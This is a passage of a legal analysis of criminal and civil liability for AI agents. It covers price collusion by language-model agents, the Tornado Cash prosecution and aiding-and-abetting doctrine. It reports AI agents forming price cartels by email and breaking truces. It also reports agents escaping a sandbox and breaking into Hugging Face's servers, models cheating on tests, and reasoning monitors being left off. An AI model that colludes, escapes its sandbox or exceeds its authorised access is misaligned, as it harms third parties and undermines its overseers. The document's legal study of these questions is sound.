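California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. A company breaks the law if it uses or distributes one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. The word "distributes" plainly brings vendors within the statute. AB 325 also lets plaintiffs sue without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the competitors. But it still requires an agreement or coercion, so a vendor that does no more than Cendyn was alleged to have done probably remains safe.

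European law requires less, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping their online discounts at 3 per cent, then enforced the cap in its software. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not object. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the same court upheld fines totalling €348,000 on a consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel in plastics additives but sold none itself. A software vendor that knowingly runs a cartel for its customers could therefore be liable in the EU as a participant.

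### Agents that raise prices without instruction

Companies may not even need to share software. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of a competing product for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and they were told to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level under both.

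The prompts differed by a few sentences. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. The first led to higher prices, with combined profits close to a monopolist's. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. When the researchers inserted such a sentence into an agent's notes, the agent raised its price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, so the notes had some influence on prices. The main result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

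These numbers could help a plaintiff's economist, but they don't prove an agreement. American courts generally allow competitors to watch each other's prices and follow them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that this tolerance for human executives should not extend to AI agents, and proposes that agents be certified before they make market decisions. This is an argument for new regulation, because the current Sherman Act requires an agreement whether people or programs set the prices.

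High prices are also less clear evidence of agreement than they seem. In a real cartel, members keep prices up because they expect the others to punish anyone who cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a simulated market partway through and forcing one agent in the copy to cheat. For example, if both agents were charging 1.81, the researchers might cut one agent's price to 1.63 and see whether its rival cut its price too.

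Of nine models that were prompted but not specially trained, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Several others followed crude rules, such as settling on a price that depended on the currency unit. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. The resulting pairs of agents earned the same cartel-level profits, but only one kind of pair would punish cheating. A court that saw only their prices and profits could not tell the two kinds apart.

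Results vary a great deal with the model and its settings.

- *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98 per cent of rounds, while most open models tended to price below it, and one of them sold below cost for most of its runs under one prompt.
- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient agents raised prices by 57 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. Agents that cared mainly about immediate profit drove prices down.
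- Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, gave an overseer the power to veto prices. This brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight they tried.

The deployer controls several of these settings, including the prompt, how much weight the agent gives to future profit, and whether anyone can veto a price. An executive who chooses them to keep prices high may want the same outcome as a cartel, but has not agreed on it with a competitor.

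The analysis changes when agents can communicate with each other. In a Harvard Business School study, described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), 20 commercial models ran simulated vending-machine businesses for a year. Each started with $500 and was told to maximise profit, but was neither encouraged to break the law nor warned against it. In some runs, four agents competed and could email one another. Three of them formed a price cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

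Agents have also fixed prices in other simulations. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors in simulated auctions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another vending-machine contest in which Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act. The agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automated reply.

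If three human managers had sent the Triumvirate's emails, they would have committed a crime. When agents work for separate companies, a plaintiff could borrow an argument from contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract for the parties that use them even if no individual knew about it. If an agent's emails can commit its company to buy 10,000 cans of soda, it is hard to see why they could never commit it to a price. The Act was written for ordinary commerce and does not settle an antitrust case, but this is a good argument for civil liability.

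A criminal case would need a human with the necessary intent. Glad places that intent in the human decision to contribute to the system and rely on it, and would ask whether the person knowingly used it to do what he could not lawfully do directly. On that view, a manager who reads the emails, understands them and leaves the agent running for the sake of profit margins may well be a conspirator, but one who never saw them is not. The model's developer is further removed, because it does not compete in the market and normally hasn't read the emails.

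### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Roman Storm's case concerns people who undoubtedly agreed with each other but say they agreed only to build software. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Users paid coins into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a different address, which hid the link between the two addresses. The pools ran automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 the founders gave up the power to change them. Prosecutors alleged that criminals laundered more than $1 billion through the service, including hundreds of millions for a North Korean hacking group.

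Prosecutors charged Storm with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges.

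The split verdict fits the difference between agreeing to build something and agreeing to a crime, although jurors do not give reasons. On the licensing charge, prosecutors relied on a provision against transmitting money the defendant knows to be criminal. They had to prove that Storm knew what was passing through the service he had agreed to run, but not that he wanted to help the hackers hide it. The money-laundering charge required proof of something much closer to sharing the hackers' aims, and at least one juror was not persuaded.

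Storm's main defence was that nobody controlled the pools. Prosecutors pointed to what the founders still ran, including the website through which most people used the service. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights and has no further involvement resembles the founders after they gave up control of the pools. If it also hosts the model, or maintains the scaffold through which known criminals use it, it can switch that service off, and each month it declines to do so is further evidence against it. A Dutch court was less receptive to arguments about autonomous software, and in 2024 it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

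Operators who keep control of a mixer have an even weaker argument. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that prosecutors had brought the case in a proper place and had reliable forensic evidence linking him to the service. Those rulings do not help decide how far removed a developer must be from its software before an agreement to build it is innocent.

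In Storm's case, the founders' agreement to run the service could itself be an agreement to commit an offence, because Congress had already made it a crime to run certain kinds of money-transmitting business. By contrast, no general federal statute makes it a crime to run an AI agent without a licence or without adequate safeguards. If Congress passed one, two executives who knowingly agreed to launch an agent in breach of it could be conspirators even if neither wanted the agent to break into anything.

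## Testing for criminal aiding and abetting

Supplying a model, a scaffold or computing power is easier to describe as help than as encouragement or agreement, so aiding and abetting fits technology companies better than the other criminal accessory rules do. The missing principal is still an obstacle. To test the rest of the doctrine, suppose that a legislature had made AI agents capable of committing crimes, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face were principals. Suppose also that OpenAI's three roles belonged to separate companies: a developer that ran the model on its own servers, a vendor that supplied the scaffold, and a start-up that ran the tests.

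### The act and the intent

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), prosecutors must prove that someone committed a federal crime, that the defendant took an affirmative step to further it, and that he meant to help it succeed. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond went to a park with two other people to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs. One of the sellers then fired a gun, but witnesses disagreed about which one. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided the crime of using a gun in a drug deal.

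The Court readily found that Rosemond had committed the necessary act, because he had helped with the drug sale, which was one part of the offence, and help with any part is enough, however small. English law requires just as little. Krook cites *R v Giannetto*, in which the court thought that a husband who hears of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has done enough to encourage the killing. An agent cannot take its next step without a model to generate it and a scaffold to carry it out, so the developer and the vendor have plainly helped. A case against either will therefore usually depend on intent.

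Intent must extend to the whole crime, which for Rosemond meant an armed drug sale. He had to know about the gun early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. The jury instructions had not explained this, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back. The Court called the required knowledge "advance knowledge", but Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in a partial dissent that the phrase can include knowledge gained during the crime, if the person still has a realistic chance to leave.

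A start-up that wants its agents to attack the programs in an exercise intends something lawful. To be an accessory to a break-in, someone at the start-up must know that the agents are entering other people's computers, or are going to, while it is still possible to stop them. There was time to stop them in the Hugging Face break-in, because according to OpenAI the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

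The Court accepted that someone may carry on for a good reason without intending the crime. If a seller notices the gun only as the deal is closing, finishing the sale may be safer than running away, and a jury may find that he never intended an armed sale. A security team could make the same argument if it spotted an attack and left the agents running for an hour to find out which passwords they had stolen. Alito objected that a person can have a good motive and still intend the crime, and that defendants should have to prove such excuses. He had a point about evidence, because a company's reasons for leaving an agent running will mostly be in its own messages. But his view did not prevail, so prosecutors must show that the team had a realistic chance to stop.

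### Suppliers who know but do not care

Rosemond took part in the drug deal himself, so full knowledge of the plan would have shown intent even if he had misgivings. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether knowledge also shows intent when a gun-shop owner sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. The start-up resembles Rosemond because it runs the agents for its own purposes. The developer and the vendor are more like the gun-shop owner, so the law is least certain for them.

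Just Security compares two prosecutions that help fill this gap. Employees of Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, rewrote advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached customers on getting past its moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx, by contrast, shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies the same way it shipped everything else. Prosecutors alleged it continued after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had wanted to hear from two federal drug agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop.

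Neither case settles the question. The Backpage prosecution relied on a statute with its own intent requirement, and prosecutors abandoned the FedEx case, so it set no precedent. Still, a developer that treats a criminal like any other customer is in a much better position than one that helps him get round its filters. FedEx's argument would be weaker for a developer that the police had told to close a particular account. Even a doubtful criminal case can be expensive. UPS, for example, paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

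In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". This was a statement of policy, which a later official can change. Prosecutors still sought a second trial of Roman Storm, the Tornado Cash developer, seven months later.

English law is tougher on the gun seller. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was nearly four tons over the limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence, although neither the Board nor the operator had anything to gain from it. One judge added that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accessory even if he cares only about the money. If a developer's staff see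 a customer's AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems and keep serving the agent, the developer would have trouble distinguishing its position from the weighbridge operator's.

### Wilful blindness

A company cannot always escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the fryer had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the design.

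The Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because a jury could find both that Pentalpha believed SEB's fryer was probably patented and that it took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. But the Court rejected the lower court's looser standard, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". This was a civil patent case, but the Court took the test it applied from criminal law.

A company's own red-team results, from exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave, will rarely establish willful blindness. They usually show only a known risk, and commissioning such tests is the opposite of deliberately avoiding knowledge.

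Launching many agents complicates this. Suppose the red team finds that the model attacks an outside computer in one trial out of 1,000. If the start-up launches 10,000 agents under the same conditions, it should expect about ten attacks, and if the runs are independent, the chance of no attacks is about 1 in 22,000. A manager who has done this calculation is practically certain that at least one agent will attack an outside computer.

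A gun manufacturer is just as statistically certain that some of its customers will commit crimes, and in *Smith & Wesson* that did not make it an accessory. However, the manufacturer's customers make their own choices, while the start-up launches all 10,000 agents itself and can stop them. The start-up could reply that it knows neither the victim nor the method, and so lacks the knowledge of the crime's "extent and character" that *Rosemond* requires. That reply has some force but is not conclusive, since a person who sends out thieves can be an accessory without knowing which houses they will rob.

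The more closely earlier incidents resemble the later crime, the stronger they are as evidence. OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May and 26 May. If a manager had heard about both episodes, concluded that more were probably under way, and told staff not to check, he would have been wilfully blind. No public information suggests that this happened.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. During the attack, one agent wrote that its conduct was "arguably unauthorized". Leaving the monitors off was wilful blindness only if somebody believed that the agents were probably attacking outsiders and left the monitors off to avoid confirming it. A company would come closest to Pentalpha's conduct if it asked an outside auditor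 to approve a restart but withheld the report of the last escape.

### Rules that require less

The Model Penal Code is stricter than federal law in one respect. Under § 2.06(3), an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, so neither knowledge nor wilful blindness is enough. Section 2.06(4) relaxes this for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. An accomplice in the conduct that causes the result needs only the state of mind that the offence requires for that result. A passenger who urges a driver to run a red light can be guilty of negligent homicide if the car kills a pedestrian, even if he did not want anyone hurt.

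Suppose the vendor helps the start-up release its agents onto a hospital's live network, and both know the hospital has not agreed. An agent disables a ventilator and a patient dies. Because the vendor wanted the agents on that network, prosecutors need only prove, for negligent homicide, that it was grossly careless about the danger to life. If the vendor thought the agents were in a sealed test, it was not an accomplice in that conduct, so § 2.06(4) would not apply. The CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage, discussed under the company's own fault, also requires intentional access.

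New York's offence of criminal facilitation suits the indifferent supplier much better. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, a person commits the offence if, "believing it probable that he is rendering aid" to someone who intends to commit a crime, he provides the means or opportunity and in fact helps that person commit a felony. The helper need not want the crime or be sure of it. If a developer's fraud team concludes that an account probably belongs to an extortionist and its managers keep the account open, the managers risk liability. The offence is only a misdemeanour, with a maximum of 364 days in jail. It also probably requires a belief about a particular person, and a developer does not have that belief merely because it knows that some of its customers are criminals.

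English law was looser until *R v Jogee* (2016) ended liability for mere foresight. Ameen Jogee stood at the door of a house and urged on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death inside. A jury convicted Jogee of murder under a rule that required him only to foresee that Hirsi might stab the man intending serious injury. The UK Supreme Court held that the courts had been wrong to adopt this rule more than thirty years earlier, and at a retrial a jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead.

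In England, a manager who foresees that agents might attack outsiders and restarts a test anyway is not automatically an accessory. A jury could still infer intention from what he foresaw, and would do so more readily if he had thought an attack almost certain rather than merely possible.

German courts still treat a helper as acting intentionally if he doesn't know that a crime will happen but sees that it might and accepts that outcome. Coco describes a similar idea in international criminal law, where responsibility sometimes depends on whether a person knowingly accepted a risk. Coco's example is a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. But German courts apply a narrower rule to ordinary business services. A supplier who merely thinks that a customer might commit a crime is not liable unless the risk was so high that he had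 in effect made the customer's cause his own. That limit would normally protect a general-purpose AI service.

### When failing to stop an agent counts as help

A company that learns of an attack and does nothing may argue that it has not acted. Carolina Academic Press' *Omissions* (2022), part of a criminal law textbook, explains that under the Model Penal Code an omission is criminal only if the offence covers it or some other law, such as tort or contract law, imposes a duty to act. It notes that courts have upheld homicide convictions of people who had a duty to report a fire or to get help for someone gravely ill and failed to do so.

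Under the Delaware Code's *Liability for the conduct of another* (2025), which resembles the Model Penal Code here, a person who has a legal duty to prevent an offence and makes no proper effort to do so is an accomplice only if he intends to promote or facilitate the offence. An engineer who sleeps through an alarm is therefore not an accomplice, even if his contract requires him to answer it.

Leaving an agent running involves acts as well as an omission, because the developer's servers generate every step the agent takes and the start-up keeps supplying the computers it runs on. A taxi driver who learns halfway through a journey that his passenger is about to rob a bank helps by driving on, and prosecutors would say the same of a company that keeps an agent running. The argument does not work against a developer that has only published a model's weights, or a vendor whose scaffold runs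 on someone else's machines, because neither is still doing anything to keep the agent running.

English courts have gone further and treated inaction as aiding where the defendant had a right of control. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), the court held that a car owner who sat beside a speeding driver and let her continue had aided her offence, because he could have stopped her. A deployer has a similar power to stop its agents.

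OpenAI has since told staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who ignored this rule would find it harder to claim he had not understood what the alert meant, although an internal rule does not by itself create a legal duty.

### Three versions of the Hugging Face intrusion

The findings below are for federal law, and keep the assumption that the agents can be principals.

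| Role | No warning | General knowledge that such agents misbehave | Alert seen during the attack and ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Not an accessory | Not an accessory | Uncertain if its staff saw the alert and it hosts the model; not an accessory if it only published the weights |
| Scaffold builder | Not an accessory | Not an accessory | Uncertain if its staff saw the alert and it hosts the scaffold; otherwise not an accessory |
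| Deployer | Not an accessory | Normally not an accessory; arguable if its staff were practically certain of an attack | Probably an accessory to what the agents do next |

Nobody at the three companies has seen an agent leave its sandbox, and all three help the attack without knowing about it. Careless design of the sandbox does not make them guilty under § 2(a), because it does not punish negligent help.

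**General knowledge.** The developer knows that its models cheat on tests, and the vendor has heard of agents escaping from sandboxes. The start-up has just seen its agents take over an internal server, but it repairs the server and restarts the tests. This is close to what is publicly known about OpenAI on 7 July. The start-up knows that its agents break rules, but an attack on its own server is a different wrong from an attack on a stranger's. Prosecutors could fairly call the restart indifferent, but *Global-Tech* holds that indifference to a known risk is not knowledge. In New York, a manager would face greater legal risk if they had written before the restart that the agents would probably escape and break into another company.

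OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their agents entered other organisations' systems. If general knowledge of this danger were enough for accessory liability, each of them would risk becoming an accessory whenever it launched a capable agent, whatever precautions it took. Negligence and recklessness rules can take those precautions into account. Victims may still find it too generous to require more than general knowledge, since the companies know more about the danger than anyone else and profit from taking the risk.

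**Ignored alert.** On Saturday 11 July, agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and an alert reaches the start-up's on-call engineer. She understands that the agents are inside another company's machines, but leaves them running because the results are due on Monday. She has hours to stop them, so she meets the *Rosemond* test for the break-ins that follow, but not for the one already over. The start-up is liable too, because she was doing her job and acting at least partly for its benefit.

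Her best defence would be that she misunderstood the alert. In a hacking test, a message that an agent has taken over a server can look like success. Prosecutors would need to show that the alert named Hugging Face, or that she recognised the address as external.

If she forwards the alert to the developer and its staff understand it but keep serving the model for the fee, their case raises the gun-shop question that the Supreme Court left open. They would probably be accessories in England, but they would not be under the Model Penal Code, because they lack the purpose of promoting the break-in.

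OpenAI's position is simpler, because no alert about an attack on Hugging Face is known to have reached its staff while the attack was under way. The alert that led them to the agents came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, when it was too late for anyone to aid it.

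## Testing for civil aiding and abetting

A victim can sue a company for helping an agent even if no prosecutor would bring charges. The usual basis is § 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the companion to its rule on concerted action. Under that section, quoted in an Illinois appeal decision in the Caselaw Access Project, a plaintiff must prove that another person's breach of duty caused harm, that the defendant knew the person was breaching a duty, and that the defendant substantially helped or encouraged the breach.

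Business Law Today's *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting* explains that the plaintiff need not prove an agreement. Many of the earliest cases reportedly concerned "isolated acts of adolescents in rural society". Plaintiffs now use the rule against banks and technology companies, so courts have had to decide how much help from a business counts as substantial. Each state chooses whether to follow the Restatement. In 2017 the Texas Supreme Court noted that it had never decided whether to accept aiding and abetting claims.

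### The burglar's bookkeeper

On 5 December 1980 Bernard Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor, while burgling his house. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years.

CaseBriefsCo's *Halberstam v. Welch* describes the household Welch shared with Hamilton. Welch had no job, went out four or five evenings a week, and melted gold and silver into bars in a garage furnace. Hamilton typed the letters sent with the bars, paid the buyers' cheques into her own accounts, and kept books that showed income but no payments to suppliers. For 1978 she reported about $648,000 from sales of gold and silver and, on Welch's instructions, deducted about $499,000 in costs that nobody seems to have paid. Police later found some 3,000 stolen items in the basement.

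The federal appeals court in Washington held Hamilton liable for Halberstam's death, although she was not at his house and nobody had told her about the burglary. Mentzer's *Reading Minds* sets out the three requirements in Judge Patricia Wald's opinion for the court. The person Hamilton helped must have committed a wrong that caused injury, she must have been generally aware of her role in an illegal activity, and she must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

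The court weighed six factors to decide whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, her relation to the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the help lasted. It gave Hamilton's absence little weight compared with her five years of bookkeeping, which it took as a sign that she wanted the business to succeed.

She did not need to foresee this particular killing. It was enough that she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, because violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes. By the same reasoning, a company that knowingly helps a customer's agent collect stolen passwords could owe damages for the extortion that follows.

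### Taamneh and the general service

In 2016 Congress let victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance", and it named *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims. Relatives of one of the 39 people killed in the Islamic State's attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their sites, did too little to remove the group, and ran algorithms that recommended its posts.

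The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) explains, the Court thought applying *Halberstam*'s elements and factors rigidly could be inadequate for internet platforms. It looked instead for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The defendant must also have aided the attack that injured the plaintiffs, according to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023).

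The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak proof of one needs stronger proof of the other. A grocer who sells a terrorist food helps so little that a plaintiff would need strong evidence that he meant to support the attack, while someone who builds the terrorist a bomb can be liable on much weaker evidence of his state of mind. The platforms had given the Islamic State the same service they gave a billion other users, and nobody alleged that they knew of the planned attack.

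Mentzer finds three different tests of the defendant's state of mind in the opinion: knowledge, purpose, and an intent to facilitate that lies between them. At the hearing, the government's own lawyer agreed that a bank could be liable if it knew Osama bin Laden was using an account for terrorism, but he had trouble when Justice Alito asked about a telephone company that has learned a gangster is running his business by phone. He answered, "Perhaps not. Probably not. I mean, it depends." A model developer that has read a credible complaint about one customer's agent could plausibly compare itself to the telephone company, while the victim would compare it to the bank.

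### Gun makers and missing safeguards

In *Smith & Wesson* (2025), the Court applied the same ideas to Mexico's claim against gun manufacturers. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the Court objected that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale. A claim about a whole category of wrongs requires help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the manufacturers watched individual dealers.

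Mexico also complained that the companies had failed to develop serial numbers that criminals could not remove. The Court answered that federal law did not require them, and that leaving out such a feature does not make a manufacturer an accomplice. This reasoning weakens a claim based only on a scaffold's lack of an approval step, because failing to add a safeguard will rarely count as aiding without some independent duty to act.

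A developer whose model reaches deployers through a scaffold vendor can also argue that it is two levels away from them. But the victim of an agent will often be able to identify the agent, the run and the hour of the attack, while Mexico could not give comparable details for any gun sale.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, welcomed the decision as protection for the routine sale of legal products (*In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability*, 2025). However, the decision rests partly on a statute that shields gun manufacturers, and *Taamneh* interprets a federal law on terrorism. State courts applying § 876(b) may find both decisions persuasive but do not have to follow them.

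### Cox v. Sony

Copyright law has its own rule on helping others infringe, called contributory liability, and the U.S. Supreme Court sharply narrowed it in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices linking particular connections to illegal file-sharing. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

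The Court reversed. It held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Knowing that customers will infringe and doing too little about it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the decision apparently rejected an older test that required knowledge and a material contribution.

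The majority drew both routes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. It cited *Grokster* itself for inducement, because the software companies had marketed their programs as tools for infringement. It took the definition of a tailored service, one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses, from Justice Ginsburg's concurrence.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules, including aiding and abetting. She seems right about what *Grokster* said, but seven justices disagreed with her about how far copyright liability should go.

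She still voted for Cox. In her view, a court may infer intent when a person is substantially certain that his help will lead to a wrong, as when he hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. The notices Cox received identified an internet connection without showing who had used it to infringe. After three notices about a family's house, Cox would not know whether the infringer was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the password.

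A developer that hosts a model could know much more. Its servers process every prompt and reply, and its records can tie an attack to one account and one run. This information would help a victim show that the developer knew of the attack only after an employee had looked at it.

*Cox* matters most to AI companies when agents copy protected work. If a customer's agents scrape thousands of articles, the developer of a general-purpose model is probably not a contributory infringer merely because it knew that some customers do this. A scaffold builder that advertised its product for copying paywalled newspapers would be much closer to the defendant in *Grokster*. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, suggests that the ruling may have implications for generative AI services. *Cox* does not cover a company that does the copying itself, and it does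 not interpret § 876(b), under which knowledge of another's wrong can still be enough.

### Is running an algorithm a failure to act?

*Taamneh* described the platforms as having, at most, "stood back and watched" once their algorithms were running. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* argues that this is mistaken because a company acts continuously when it hosts content and keeps a platform working.

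The post draws on *Barber v. Superior Court*, a California case about doctors who withdrew a patient's life support. The court compared each pulse of the respirator to an injection given by hand, so switching the machine off merely ended treatment. By the same reasoning, each automated recommendation is an act by the platform. Otherwise, according to the post, companies could have AI systems act for them and then deny having acted.

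The criticism is stronger for hosted models than for social media. Twitter's algorithm sorted posts that terrorists had written, and the Court called such algorithms "agnostic as to the nature of the content". A hosted model writes the attack commands itself, on the developer's computers.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* recounts the Court's fear that ordinary merchants would become liable for any misuse of their goods, however remote their connection with the wrongdoer. A power company, for example, acts continuously too, and it supplies electricity to every hacker in its area.

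The critics can accept that. They would protect the power company because it does not know about the hacking, and they concede that *Taamneh* may have reached the right result for a similar reason. The disagreement therefore matters mainly once a developer has been warned. Under the Court's approach, a developer that has learned of a particular attack can argue that it merely failed to stop and had no duty to. That argument fails if generating the next command is an act, and for hosted models the critics describe what happens better.

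### Scoring the three roles

Suppose again that three companies split OpenAI's roles and that an AI agent can commit a civil wrong. A start-up rents a general-purpose model through a programming interface and runs it in a scaffold whose builder advertises agents that work all night without asking permission. The agents break into a stranger's servers, and the start-up's engineer reads an alert, understands it and does nothing. The developer and the scaffold builder have heard nothing about this run. The ratings below show how much each factor helps the victim.

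| Factor | General-purpose model sold by interface | Scaffold marketed for unsupervised action | Deployer who ignores an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Strong: a break-in needs skilled commands, and the model writes them | Strong: the scaffold turns those commands into actions | Strong: the attack needs machines and a network connection |
| Amount of help | Moderate: constant, but every customer gets the same | Moderate: constant and without approval steps, but the same for everyone | Strong: it supplies the task, the machines and the access |
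| Presence | Weak: its servers are running, but no employee is watching | Weak: the software runs on the start-up's machines | Strong: its engineer knows of the attack while it is happening |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Weak: an ordinary customer contract | Weak, or moderate if it built the scaffold for this client | Strong: it can stop the agents |
| State of mind | Weak: it knows only that some agents misbehave | Weak: it wants unsupervised work, not unlawful work | Strong: it knows about this attack |
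| Duration | Weak: long service, none of it with knowledge of the attack | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate: only hours, but they may cover most of the attack |

Courts do not add up the factors, and after *Taamneh* the defendant's state of mind is likely to decide most cases. The victim's best argument against the developer is that the scale of its help should make up for weak proof of knowledge. This argument probably fails because it still requires some proof of knowledge, and nobody at the developer knew anything about this attack.

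The marketing is less damaging to the scaffold builder than it looks, because many honest businesses also want software that works overnight. In *Smith & Wesson*, features that appealed to drug cartels likewise appealed to lawful buyers. An advertisement promising that the agent gets past websites' security checks would be more damaging, because it would promote the wrong itself.

A specific warning would change the developer's position more than any other fact. Suppose the victim sends the developer the account name and the logs, a member of the developer's safety team confirms the attack, and a manager keeps the account open. The developer then knows of the wrong and helps with each further step, which fits the wording of § 876(b). A federal court might still ask whether the developer wanted the attack to succeed, but a state court could reasonably leave the claim to a jury.

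### A careless deployer as the wrongdoer

The scoring assumed that an agent can commit a wrong, but in law it cannot. Because negligence is a civil wrong, civil plaintiffs can avoid this problem by claiming that the company helped a careless deployer rather than the agent, an option prosecutors mostly lack.

A start-up that restarts its agents after an escape without repairing the sandbox may be negligent towards the company its agents attack next. A developer that has read the start-up's incident report, knows the sandbox has not been repaired and keeps supplying the model may be knowingly assisting that negligence. The plaintiff does not have to prove anything about the agent's intent.

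The Restatement's commentary applies § 876(b) to negligent acts as well as deliberate ones. The Third Restatement may treat the two separately, since aiding and abetting negligence has its own section in the table of contents of the American Law Institute's *Torts Concluding Provisions*. Courts are likely to be cautious, because a supplier seldom knows enough about a customer's precautions to be sure they are unreasonable.

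The same approach could work in Scott Shambaugh's case. If the operator of the agent that published the post attacking him was legally at fault for its publication, there is a human wrongdoer. A company that served the model would risk liability only if it learned of the operator's fault and kept supplying the agent, which then published more.

A claim of civil aiding and abetting does not work against OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion, because no separate deployer was involved. An employee who carelessly approved the restart is another person, but OpenAI would be liable as the employer for that employee's carelessness, whether or not it had helped the employee.

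### Help that is itself a breach of duty

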